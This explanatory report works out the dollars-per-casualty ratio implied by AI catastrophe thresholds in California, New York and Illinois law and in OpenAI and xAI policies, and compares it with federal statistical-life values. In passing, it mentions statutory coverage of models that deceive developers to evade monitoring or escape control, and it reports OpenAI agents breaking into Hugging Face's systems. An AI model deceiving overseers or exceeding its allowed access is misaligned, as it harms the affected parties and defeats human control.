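# The Exchange Rate Between Lives and Dollars in AI Catastrophe Thresholds

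## How AI laws and company policies define a catastrophe

AI laws and company safety policies often define a catastrophe by a number of people and a sum of money. The pair now law in three US states comes from California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted on September 29, 2025. Under SB 53, a "catastrophic risk" is, in short, a risk that a powerful AI model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or help cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million per person.

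California's definition does not set a dollar value on a life. It has a casualty test, based on the number of people harmed, and a dollar test, based on monetary loss. The implied exchange rate of $20 million comes from dividing the dollar test by the casualty test. Readers can easily mistake it for California's valuation of a life because American regulators use similar figures, not far below $20 million, when they weigh the cost of a safety rule against the deaths it would prevent.

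### The parts of the definition

The full wording appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act in an online archive of AI policy documents. The definition covers risks, so no harm has to have occurred yet. The two numbers set how severe the outcome must be, but the act sets no minimum probability and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". A company that puts the chance of a mass-casualty attack at one in a thousand must decide for itself whether that chance is material, and the state's Attorney General may disagree.

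The risk must also arise from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or started training one.

The model must also "materially contribute" to the harm, which is a looser requirement than causing it. A terrorist who releases a pathogen directly causes the resulting deaths, but a model that gave the terrorist expert help may still have materially contributed to them. The act doesn't define "materially" here either.

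The harm must then arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The act does not define "incident", so the words "single incident" could decide a case. Suppose an AI agent, acting unsupervised, steals $2 million from each of 1,000 companies over a year. The total is $2 billion, twice the dollar threshold, but each theft is far below it. The definition covers the thefts only if they count as one incident.

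Finally, the word "or" joins the casualty test and the dollar test, so meeting either is enough. An attack that kills 60 people and destroys nothing meets the definition, and so does a cyberattack that destroys $1.5 billion of property and hurts nobody. But losses are not combined across the two tests. A disaster with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage meets neither, even though the total loss would be $1.7 billion at $20 million per person. California's legislators could have set a fixed exchange rate between lives and money by writing a single weighted total, but they wrote two separate tests. They also made the casualty test count a serious injury the same as a death, so the $20 million is a figure per casualty, not per life. Other provisions exclude certain harms, such as a fall in share prices.

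### What the definition sets off

SB 53's requirements for catastrophic risk are mostly about documentation. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses, manages and reduces catastrophic risk, follow that framework, and review it at least once a year.

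The framework that state law requires must cover ten topics, including the thresholds the company uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law sets the size of the harm, and the company chooses which warning signs, such as a model's performance on a test of biological knowledge, it will treat as evidence that the model could lead to harm of that size. The legislature noted in its findings that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. A company may still use different casualty and dollar figures in its own policy, but the framework it publishes under the law must address risks at the level the law sets.

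The same definition governs several other duties:

- Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large frontier developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models.
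- No frontier developer, large or small, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.
- Employees who work on safety may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk without retaliation. For this purpose the act repeats the definition with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model", so the protection extends to a frontier developer's smaller models.

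Frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reporting duty can start at one injured person, but the only threshold for property damage is $1 billion. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, a loss of control over a model that injures one person, and a theft of model weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) that leads to one injury. The act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, developers need not report an unsupervised cyberattack that destroys $900 million of property, injures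 nobody and involves no such deception.

A large frontier developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, depending on how severe it is. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty. It applies to failures to publish, report, tell the truth or follow the company's own framework, but not to causing a catastrophe. If a model contributed to an attack that killed 60 people, a developer that had published an adequate framework, followed it and reported the attack on time would owe nothing under SB 53. The act also gives victims no compensation, although it leaves intact any claims they have under other law.

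California's SB 53 does not ban the release of dangerous models, but it requires companies to comply with their own frameworks, so a company whose framework rules out releasing a model above a certain risk would violate that duty by releasing one. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency, and as much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. New York's law originally went further. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes how the original version prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant death or serious injury to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damages. Legislators removed the prohibition in 2026,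 when they adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk.

The act also doesn't require cost-benefit analysis. The legislature's findings include a general statement that AI policy should balance the technology's benefits against its risks, but no company or official has a duty under the act to compare the cost of a safeguard with the value of the harm it prevents. A company assessing a possible disaster only has to determine whether it crosses the threshold. Above that threshold, 51 deaths and 51,000 deaths have the same effect on whether the duties apply, whereas anyone using a price per life would have to treat them very differently.

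These consequences may become more serious. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), Newsom signed an executive order on September 18, 2026 that convened experts to recommend ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. The order also contemplated placing independent verifiers inside frontier AI companies. Two months later, California published recommendations that include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, as Varona reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026). If legislators attach duties like these to the existing definition, its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion will matter much more than they do now.

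### Three states, one definition

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* reproduces California's definition almost word for word, including the list of things the model must do for the definition to apply. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law, Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), on July 6, 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same tests in the same order, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The three laws differ in their other provisions.

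| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Casualty test | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | Same | Same |
| Dollar test | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
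| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The New York and Illinois texts also state that they create no private right of action, so a member of the public cannot sue a developer for breaking them. In all three states, the Attorney General seeks the penalties shown in the table.

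Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws amount to a de facto national standard, since developers will deploy the same models in these states and across the country. That seems right as a description of compliance work, but Congress could override the state laws. Cooley reported that the White House was urging Congress to do so in March 2026, and SB 53 includes a clause that yields to any federal law that preempts it.

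Every year, starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which contain the law's computing and revenue thresholds. This review does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", so legislators would have to revisit its 50-person and $1 billion thresholds on their own initiative. New York and Illinois require periodic reports that may recommend updates to any part of their laws, with the first due in 2028 and 2029 respectively.

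### The value of a statistical life

The figure that invites comparison with $20 million is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount that people would together pay for small cuts in risk that add up to one expected death avoided. Suppose that each of 100,000 people faces a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and that each would pay $137 to remove it. Removing the hazard for everyone avoids one expected death, because 100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1. Together the group would pay 100,000 × $137, or $13.7 million, and that sum is the VSL. Dividing one person's payment by the reduction in that person's risk gives the same answer:

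VSL = $137 ÷ 0.00001 = $13.7 million

The $137 is chosen to correspond to the $13.7 million that the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) lists for analyses with a base year of 2024. The guidance lists $14.2 million for 2025.

In the example, nobody knows whose death the money would prevent, and nobody is selling a life. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives a similar example in *Mortality Risk Valuation*, in which 100,000 people pay $100 each, and warns that the result does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says the value of a statistical life (VSL) measures the value of reductions in risk, not of life as such. Economists infer the amounts from choices people make between money and safety, such as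 buying smoke detectors or optional safety features for a car, or accepting a riskier job for higher pay.

Agencies multiply the value of a statistical life (VSL) by the number of deaths a rule is expected to prevent. If a rule would cut the yearly risk of death by one in a million for each of 30 million people, it would prevent 30 expected deaths a year. At $13.7 million each, the benefit is $411 million a year, which the agency compares with the rule's cost. According to EPA, a presidential executive order requires a formal cost-benefit analysis for rules with an economic impact of $100 million or more.

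SB 53 has no equivalent step, so it is unclear what comparing $20 million with $13.7 million would establish. The ratio itself is uncertain, because the casualty test includes injuries and other laws and policies use other pairs of numbers. It is also unclear whether legislators intended the ratio. They may have had a price in mind, or they may have picked two round numbers that each sounded like a catastrophe. New York halved its casualty figure in 2026 and kept the billion-dollar figure, and Cooley presents the change as alignment with California, not as a new view of what a life is worth. Whatever the ratio's origin, the companies, officials and courts that have to apply the threshold may still take it as a sign of how large a financial loss the law treats as equivalent to 50 casualties.

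## Working out the dollars per life that a threshold implies

Dividing a dollar test by a casualty test takes one line of arithmetic. Most mistakes come from misreading the text beforehand, so most of the procedure is about reading:

1. Copy the exact words of both tests from the current version, including phrases such as "more than" and "at least".
2. Note what each test counts. A casualty test may count deaths alone or deaths and injuries together, and a dollar test may count property damage alone or economic loss of any kind.
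3. Divide the dollars by the people, and give the answer the unit that the casualty test uses.
4. Where a text has a word such as "thousands" in place of a number, divide again with the smallest and largest values the word allows, and state both results.

In AGORA's copy of California's SB 53, the casualty test is "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The smallest group that meets this test is 51 people, and $1 billion divided by 51 is $19.6 million. Since the test counts serious injuries as well as deaths, the threshold implies about $20 million per casualty.

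### Deaths and casualties

California's casualty test counts deaths and serious injuries equally, so an attack that kills 10 people and seriously injures 41 meets it just as an attack that kills 51 would. Dividing $1 billion by the 10 deaths gives $100 million per death, while treating all 51 casualties as deaths gives about $20 million. If all 51 people survived with serious injuries, there would be no deaths to divide by. The test therefore implies a price per death only if the reader also decides what fraction of a death a serious injury is worth, as regulators do when they price injuries.

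The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* correctly describes New York's original test as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, but its comparison table shortens this to "100+ deaths" and California's test to "50+ deaths". A compliance officer who relied on the table would wrongly exclude a chemical release that blinds 200 people and kills nobody. A smaller error is that "50+" includes a disaster with exactly 50 casualties, while California's test requires more than 50.

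### Bills and laws with other numbers

New York's original test gives $10 million per casualty. The figure is exact here because the wording was "100 or more" people and "at least" one billion dollars. Legislators replaced the test before the law was due to take effect, so it never bound any developer. Using the numbers from an article written in the winter of 2025–26 will give half the current rate.

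SB 53 went through the same change before it passed. An early analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a draft with thresholds of more than 100 casualties and more than $1 billion in "damage to rights in money or property", which also works out to $10 million per casualty. By the committee's later analysis, the casualty threshold had dropped to 50.

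In both states the implied exchange rate doubled because legislators halved the number of people and left the dollar amount unchanged. The lower number brought smaller mass-casualty events within the definition. An attack that kills or seriously injures 70 people is a catastrophe under the enacted laws but would not have been one under the earlier texts.

A low threshold and a high one can imply the same rate. A law with a casualty test of 5 people and a dollar test of $100 million would imply $20 million per casualty, and so would a law with tests of 5,000 people and $100 billion. The first law would cover a serious factory explosion, while the second would exclude almost every industrial accident on record. Anyone quoting an implied rate should therefore also give the casualty and dollar tests behind it.

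Some texts imply no rate. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes California's vetoed SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. The bill's definition of "critical harm" listed $500 million in damage alongside "mass casualties", but the bill didn't say how many casualties that required. The rate would be $50 million per casualty if it required 10 and $5 million if it required 100. The phrase doesn't favor either number, so the correct entry for SB 1047 is "none".

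### OpenAI's two definitions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for managing its models' most dangerous capabilities, gives the vaguest pair of casualty and dollar figures that still allows a calculation. OpenAI closely tracks a capability, such as helping novices make biological weapons, only if it could plausibly lead to "severe harm". A footnote defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of "thousands of people" or "hundreds of billions of dollars" in economic damage.

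Both quantities are plurals, so each covers a span. Let *d* be the number of hundreds of billions of dollars and *p* the number of thousands of people. Then:

Implied exchange rate = (*d* × $100 billion) ÷ (*p* × 1,000) = (*d* ÷ *p*) × $100 million

In ordinary usage *d* and *p* can each be anything from 2 to 9. The extreme combinations give these results:

| "Thousands of people" read as | "Hundreds of billions" read as | Rate per person killed or gravely injured |
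|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | $200 billion | $22 million |
| 2,000 | $200 billion | $100 million |
| 9,000 | $900 billion | $100 million |
| 2,000 | $900 billion | $450 million |

If "thousands" covers numbers up to just under 10,000, the lowest rate falls to about $20 million per person. The highest rate the wording allows is about $450 million, more than 20 times as much. These limits are not firm, because a reporter might well write "thousands" of a disaster that killed 15,000 people, which would lower the bottom of the range to about $13 million.

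The implied rate is $100 million per life if OpenAI's staff read "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" at their lowest normal values, 2,000 people and $200 billion. The argument for using these values is that a threshold takes effect at the smallest harm that meets it, but nothing in the framework requires staff to read the words that way. If they take "thousands" to mean something like 5,000 deaths and keep $200 billion for the dollar test, the rate is $40 million. A cruder shortcut, dividing $100 billion by 1,000 people, also gives $100 million, but "thousands" doesn't normally include 1,000, and "hundreds of billions" doesn't normally include $100 billion.

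OpenAI's units also differ from California's. OpenAI counts economic damage, which is broader than property damage, and "grave" injuries where the state laws count "serious" ones. Even if someone at OpenAI had $20 million per person in mind, that figure would not be equivalent to the $20 million in SB 53.

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, the dollar threshold was already hundreds of billions, but the casualty threshold was "the severe harm or death of many individuals". "Many" could mean 50 people or 50 million, so that version implies no exchange rate. The 2025 version replaced "many individuals" with "thousands of people", which made it possible to calculate a range. In that version, OpenAI explained that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

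OpenAI published a second definition on May 28, 2026, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet new legal requirements, including SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework commits OpenAI to assessing the risk that a model will help cause a single incident with "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in lost or damaged property, which implies $20 million per death. This wording leaves out the serious injuries in SB 53, but the omission is probably shorthand, because the framework also adopts SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risks" and a paraphrase could not reduce OpenAI's legal duties.

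One company therefore uses two rates, $20 million per death in the governance framework it wrote for regulators and between about $20 million and about $450 million per person in its own older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. The thresholds themselves differ even more than the rates. At the lowest readings, the *Preparedness Framework* requires about 40 times as many casualties and 200 times as much financial loss as the governance framework. A cyberattack that destroys $30 billion of property and hurts nobody is 30 times the governance framework's dollar threshold but falls well short of "severe harm" in the *Preparedness Framework*.

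OpenAI says the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently because the *Preparedness Framework* reflects its own evolving practices, including some that go further than the law requires. Its safeguards may go further, but on severity, its definition covers fewer disasters than the law's.

This arrangement may not last. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the *Preparedness Framework*, weeks after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was already rewriting the document. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to classify Astra, the company's newest model, as having "Critical" cybersecurity capabilities. In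 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new practices such as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use.

OpenAI appears not to have published the rewritten framework by December 4, 2026, so the 2025 footnote still applies. If the new version replaces the plurals in the definition of severe harm with exact figures, the range will narrow to a single rate. If it returns to "many individuals", no rate can be calculated.

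### xAI's abandoned pair

Until mid-2026, xAI, the company behind the Grok models, had a pair of thresholds that implied a price per death. Under its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), its models were to apply heightened safeguards to certain user requests, especially those with a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of leading to a disaster that would kill more than 100 people or do over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or a cyberterrorist attack on critical infrastructure. The casualty threshold leaves out injuries, so the implied exchange rate is $10 million per death.

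New York's original law gives the same quotient, but its casualty test was much easier to meet. An attack that killed 60 people and seriously injured 400 would have caused more than four times the casualties New York's test required, but would not have met xAI's, which required at least 101 deaths.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since June 30, 2026, no longer contains a casualty figure or a dollar figure. Under this framework, xAI's models apply heightened safeguards when a user's prompts show an intent to develop, use or spread weapons of mass destruction, regardless of the size of the likely harm.

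Both the old pair and the new trigger concern what users ask for. The 2025 framework also had numbers of a different kind, which someone searching for figures could pick up by mistake. For example, xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That limit applies to the model's behavior in a test and is unrelated to how many people a disaster would kill.

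### The rates side by side

The table gives each text's status in early December 2026. A rate "per casualty" covers people killed or seriously injured.

| Text | Casualty test | Dollar test | Implied exchange rate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | $20 million per casualty | In force |
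| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same | Same | $20 million per casualty | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same | $20 million per casualty | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| SB 53, earlier draft | More than 100 people dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | $10 million per casualty | Superseded before enactment |
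| RAISE Act, as first signed | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion in damage | $10 million per casualty | Superseded in March 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million in damage | None | Vetoed in 2024 |
| OpenAI *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or loss | $20 million per death | Current |
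| OpenAI *Preparedness Framework*, 2025 | "Thousands" dead or gravely injured | "Hundreds of billions" in economic damage | About $20 million to about $450 million per person | Current; rewrite announced |
| OpenAI *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* | "Many individuals" dead or severely harmed | "Hundreds of billions" in economic damage | None | Superseded in 2025 |
| xAI *Risk Management Framework*, 2025 | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion in damages | $10 million per death | Superseded in June 2026 |

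### Developers that give no figures

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, doesn't define catastrophe by numbers, so it gives no figures from which to calculate dollars per life. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. Anthropic notes in a footnote that it isn't adopting any statutory definition of the term. It describes the policy as voluntary and, like OpenAI, has a separate document for legal compliance, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers SB 53.

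The policy does offer one yardstick in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which concerns weapons that could have consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". But dividing the pandemic's economic cost by its death toll would not give an implied exchange rate. With a pair such as California's, it makes sense to ask how much of one harm is equivalent to the other, because either is enough to meet the threshold. The pandemic killed people and damaged economies together, so the ratio would describe that one event and not how much economic damage Anthropic would consider as bad as a given number of deaths.

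Other large developers also seem to define severity in words. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The passages it quotes on capability thresholds refer to "severe harm" for Google DeepMind, a "catastrophic outcome" for Meta and "severe public safety risks" for Amazon, without giving a number of casualties or a sum of money. These are only extracts, so one of the policies could include a figure elsewhere, and companies revise them often.

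In the passage METR quotes, Microsoft prefers qualitative capability thresholds because they offer flexibility while methods for assessing AI risk are still developing. The European code of practice similarly requires companies to define their risk tiers by what a model can do. There is a good case for this approach for testing models, because a developer can measure whether a model helps a novice grow a pathogen but not how many people the novice would go on to kill.

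The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot tell how large a disaster has to be before the company's policy treats it as severe. A developer that concludes its model poses no risk of severe harm may have ruled out an attack that kills 60 people, or only one that kills 60,000. SB 53's thresholds for casualties and dollar damage partly solve this problem for the developers it covers.

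## Official values of a statistical life to compare with

American regulators use different values of a statistical life (VSL). Their recent central figures run from $10.7 million to $14.2 million per expected death avoided, with much wider ranges around them. The three state laws' implied exchange rate of $20 million per casualty is above all of these central figures but within the range that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes.

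### How economists estimate the VSL

The most widely cited estimates of the VSL come from the extra pay workers receive for riskier jobs. If two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 a year more, the VSL is $1,000 ÷ 0.0001, or $10 million.

Jobs differ in many ways besides the risk of death, so researchers use regression, a statistical method, to estimate how much of the difference in pay is associated with that risk after accounting for education, industry and other factors. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) describes the main weaknesses of this method. Researchers need good data on everything else that affects pay, and they have to assume that workers know the risks they run. Some workers misjudge those risks, while others know more about the hazards of their own site than a national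 average can show.

In *Horseshoe theory meets cost benefit analysis horseshoe wins* (2026), a statistician also finds the wage studies unconvincing because he thinks researchers adjust for too few background variables, then fit many regressions and stop when the answer has the right sign and a reasonable size. If they do, the published estimates partly reflect what economists already expected a life to be worth. He still accepts putting dollars and lives on one scale, and he thinks a fixed price per life is a useful baseline for allocating resources.

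The Department of Transportation's own figure depends heavily on such judgments. In 2013 its analysts identified 15 wage studies that used a complete federal count of workplace deaths. They set aside three that gave no figure for workers in general and a fourth that measured risk by occupation alone. They dropped two more, with estimates of $21.7 million and $36.2 million in 2012 dollars, as implausibly high. The remaining nine average $9.1 million, and every later figure from the department is that average adjusted for prices and incomes. The department had reasons for thinking the high estimates were biased, including how the regressions were set up, but averaging all 12 studies that gave a general figure produces $12.4 million. If that average had grown at the same rate as the official one, it would now be about $19.4 million, almost exactly SB 53's ratio.

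Studies of what people buy have weaknesses too. A bicycle helmet's price shows only that the buyer valued the helmet at that much or more, and buyers also care about style and comfort. For seat belts, researchers have to estimate the dollar value of the time and inconvenience of buckling up. The department considers car purchases the least troublesome, because safety features have visible prices and come in cheaper and more expensive versions.

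The other main approach is to ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk. Surveys can describe the risk exactly and cover hazards that markets don't price, but respondents don't spend real money, and their answers often don't rise in proportion to the risk. If people would pay $50 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk but only $60 to remove one twice as large, the first answer gives a VSL of $5 million and the second gives $3 million.

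EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) combines 26 estimates published between 1974 and 1991, 21 from labor markets and five from surveys. They range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million in 2022 dollars, and the four above $20 million all come from labor markets. EPA acknowledges that most of the labor-market estimates may contain considerable measurement error and that the studies may reflect outdated preferences.

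Three of the 26 estimates come from a 1991 study by Kniesner and Leeth, who put the VSL at $1.3 million in the United States, $7.4 million in Australia and $17 million in Japan. Income differences can't plausibly explain the gap between the United States and Japan. The evidence from outside the US has grown a great deal since then. According to Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, in 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development reviewed 277 studies from 49 countries.

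### The agencies' figures

| Agency | Central VSL | Dollars of | Published range or spread | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | 2025 | $5.4 million to $13.4 million around a 2015 value of $9.6 million | Nine wage studies |
| HHS | $14.1 million, for deaths avoided in 2026 | 2025 | $6.6 million to $21.5 million | A review of wage and survey research |
| EPA | $10.7 million | 2022 | Standard deviation of $7.2 million | 26 estimates from 1974 to 1991 |
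| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | $6.6 million (out of date) | 2015 | None | Values from the Federal Aviation Administration |

The U.S. Department of Transportation lists a value of $9.1 million for 2012, so a federal value quoted from an old article may be off by a third. If the department's 2015 range had grown in proportion to its central value, the range would now be about $8 million to $19.8 million.

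The HHS figure comes from *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026). The department commissioned a literature review that found values from $4.2 million to $13.7 million in 2013 dollars, with a midpoint of $9 million. Inflation and rising real earnings have since added about 55%. HHS expects the VSL to keep growing by about 1.1% a year beyond inflation, which would raise the central figure to $15.6 million by 2035.

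EPA tells its analysts to update the $10.7 million to the base year of each analysis. If it grew at the same rate as the Transportation Department's value has since 2022, it would be about $12.2 million for 2025. From 2004 to 2008, EPA's air office used a lower VSL, $5.5 million in 2000 dollars, without changing the agency's official guidance or submitting the new figure to peer review.

FEMA uses a VSL to decide whether projects such as flood defenses are worth funding. The consultancy Tidal Basin Group's *Proper Benefit Cost Analysis Key in Mitigation Grant Application* gives FEMA's value as $5.8 million for 2009 and $6.6 million for 2015, when the Transportation Department was using $9.6 million. FEMA has since issued newer values, so the $6.6 million is useful only as history. FEMA's *Standard Economic Value Methodology Report* (2023) says the agency does not endorse using its values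 outside its own grant programs, and testing an AI law would be such a use.

### EPA stops pricing some deaths

On January 12, 2026, EPA released an economic analysis of its final rule on emissions from new combustion turbines, the gas-burning engines in many power plants. EPA (2026) states that it is "no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone". PM2.5 is fine particulate matter, including soot, that can lodge deep in the lungs. The reports of a change are accurate, but EPA did not set the value of a life to zero or replace its $10.7 million default. EPA says it will keep estimating emissions in tons until it is confident enough in its modeling to assign dollar values to the health effects. The analysis therefore gives readers no death count to multiply by $10.7 million.

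EPA's reasons mostly concern how many deaths a rule prevents. Its older method multiplied each ton of pollution by an average national benefit, although the harm from a ton depends on the weather, local air chemistry and how many people live nearby. EPA also considers the health effects less certain where the air already meets national standards. It lists how mortality is valued as another uncertainty, but gives that far less attention. Business groups had a separate complaint. Jeff Holmstead, an industry lawyer at Bracewell, argues that the government relied too heavily on particulate benefits when it set limits on other pollutants, such as mercury (Bracewell, 2026).

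Hubbell and Krupnick, economists at the research institution Resources for the Future, answer that EPA has published ranges and sensitivity tests beside its central estimates for decades, and that the costs of regulation are uncertain too. Hubbell once led the EPA group that did this work, so he is defending methods he helped build. Their point about costs is still hard to rebut, because the turbine analysis estimates the operators' savings at between $33.8 million and $87 million in present value, at a 3% discount rate, but describes the health effects only in words. Putting a dollar value on costs but not on health effects favors whichever option is cheaper for industry.

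EPA estimated in 2024 that a tighter limit on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032. At $10.7 million each, preventing those deaths is worth about $48 billion. According to Hubbell and Krupnick, reductions in fine particles and ozone have supplied most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation in recent decades, so EPA has stopped using the VSL for the pollutants where it mattered most.

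The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) instead moved closer to the other agencies. On February 24 it withdrew 2024 guidance that, according to the commission's *CPSC reverses methodology to measure benefits of safety regulations*, had counted children's lives double, and it returned to a single value for all ages. Doubling the Transportation Department's figure in the same way would value a child's life at $28.4 million, more than SB 53's $20 million.

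There was never a single official value of a statistical life, but until 2026 the major agencies assigned some dollar value to most deaths their rules prevented. Now the value depends on the cause of death. Federal agencies value a death in a truck crash at $14.2 million but may assign no dollar value to a death from soot. Anyone who compares an AI threshold with "the government's value of a life" should name the agency and the year.

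### SB 53 against the official figures

Multiplying the VSL by 50 gives the value of the deaths in the casualty test, and dividing $1 billion by the VSL gives the number of deaths equal in value to the dollar test. The Transportation Department's VSL for 2024, the last full year before California enacted SB 53, was $13.7 million. At that figure, 50 deaths are valued at $685 million, and $1 billion is equivalent to 73 deaths. The table repeats these calculations for the other values and shows the two implied exchange rates, the current $20 million per death and the $10 million in the earlier California and New York texts, as multiples of each VSL.

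| VSL used | Value of 50 deaths | Deaths equal to $1 billion | $20 million ÷ VSL | $10 million ÷ VSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation, 2024: $13.7 million | $685 million | 73 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Transportation, 2025: $14.2 million | $710 million | 70 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| HHS, central: $14.1 million | $705 million | 71 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| HHS, low: $6.6 million | $330 million | 152 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| HHS, high: $21.5 million | $1.08 billion | 47 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
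| EPA: $10.7 million in 2022 dollars | $535 million | 93 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

At the central figures, SB 53's dollar test requires more harm than its casualty test. An attack that kills 51 people meets the definition with deaths worth about $724 million at the 2025 value, while a cyberattack that destroys $724 million of property and hurts nobody falls well short. In the earlier texts, the casualty test was harder to meet, because a hundred deaths were worth about $1.4 billion. Legislators reversed the order by halving the number of people, at least for disasters in which every casualty dies.

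That conclusion does not hold under the HHS high estimate of $21.5 million per life, which values 50 deaths at slightly more than $1 billion. The safest summary is that the current threshold sets a somewhat high value on a life by official standards, but one within the range of official uncertainty. The next section considers whether a VSL is the right measure for a catastrophe at all.

### Pricing the injuries

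Those figures assume that all 50 casualties die. The state laws also count serious injuries, and the Transportation Department has a method for pricing them. Doctors grade a person's worst injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (unsurvivable) on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale (MAIS), and analysts multiply the VSL by a fraction for that grade. The department took the fractions from research on how much healthy life people lose to such injuries, because surveys of what people would pay to avoid injury rarely distinguish between grades. The truck and bus regulator's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025) uses the same fractions.

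| Injury grade | Fraction of VSL | Value per person at $14.2 million | Value of 50 people | People equal to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, moderate | 0.047 | $0.67 million | $33 million | 1,498 |
| 3, serious | 0.105 | $1.5 million | $75 million | 671 |
| 4, severe | 0.266 | $3.8 million | $189 million | 265 |
| 5, critical | 0.593 | $8.4 million | $421 million | 119 |
| Death | 1 | $14.2 million | $710 million | 70 |

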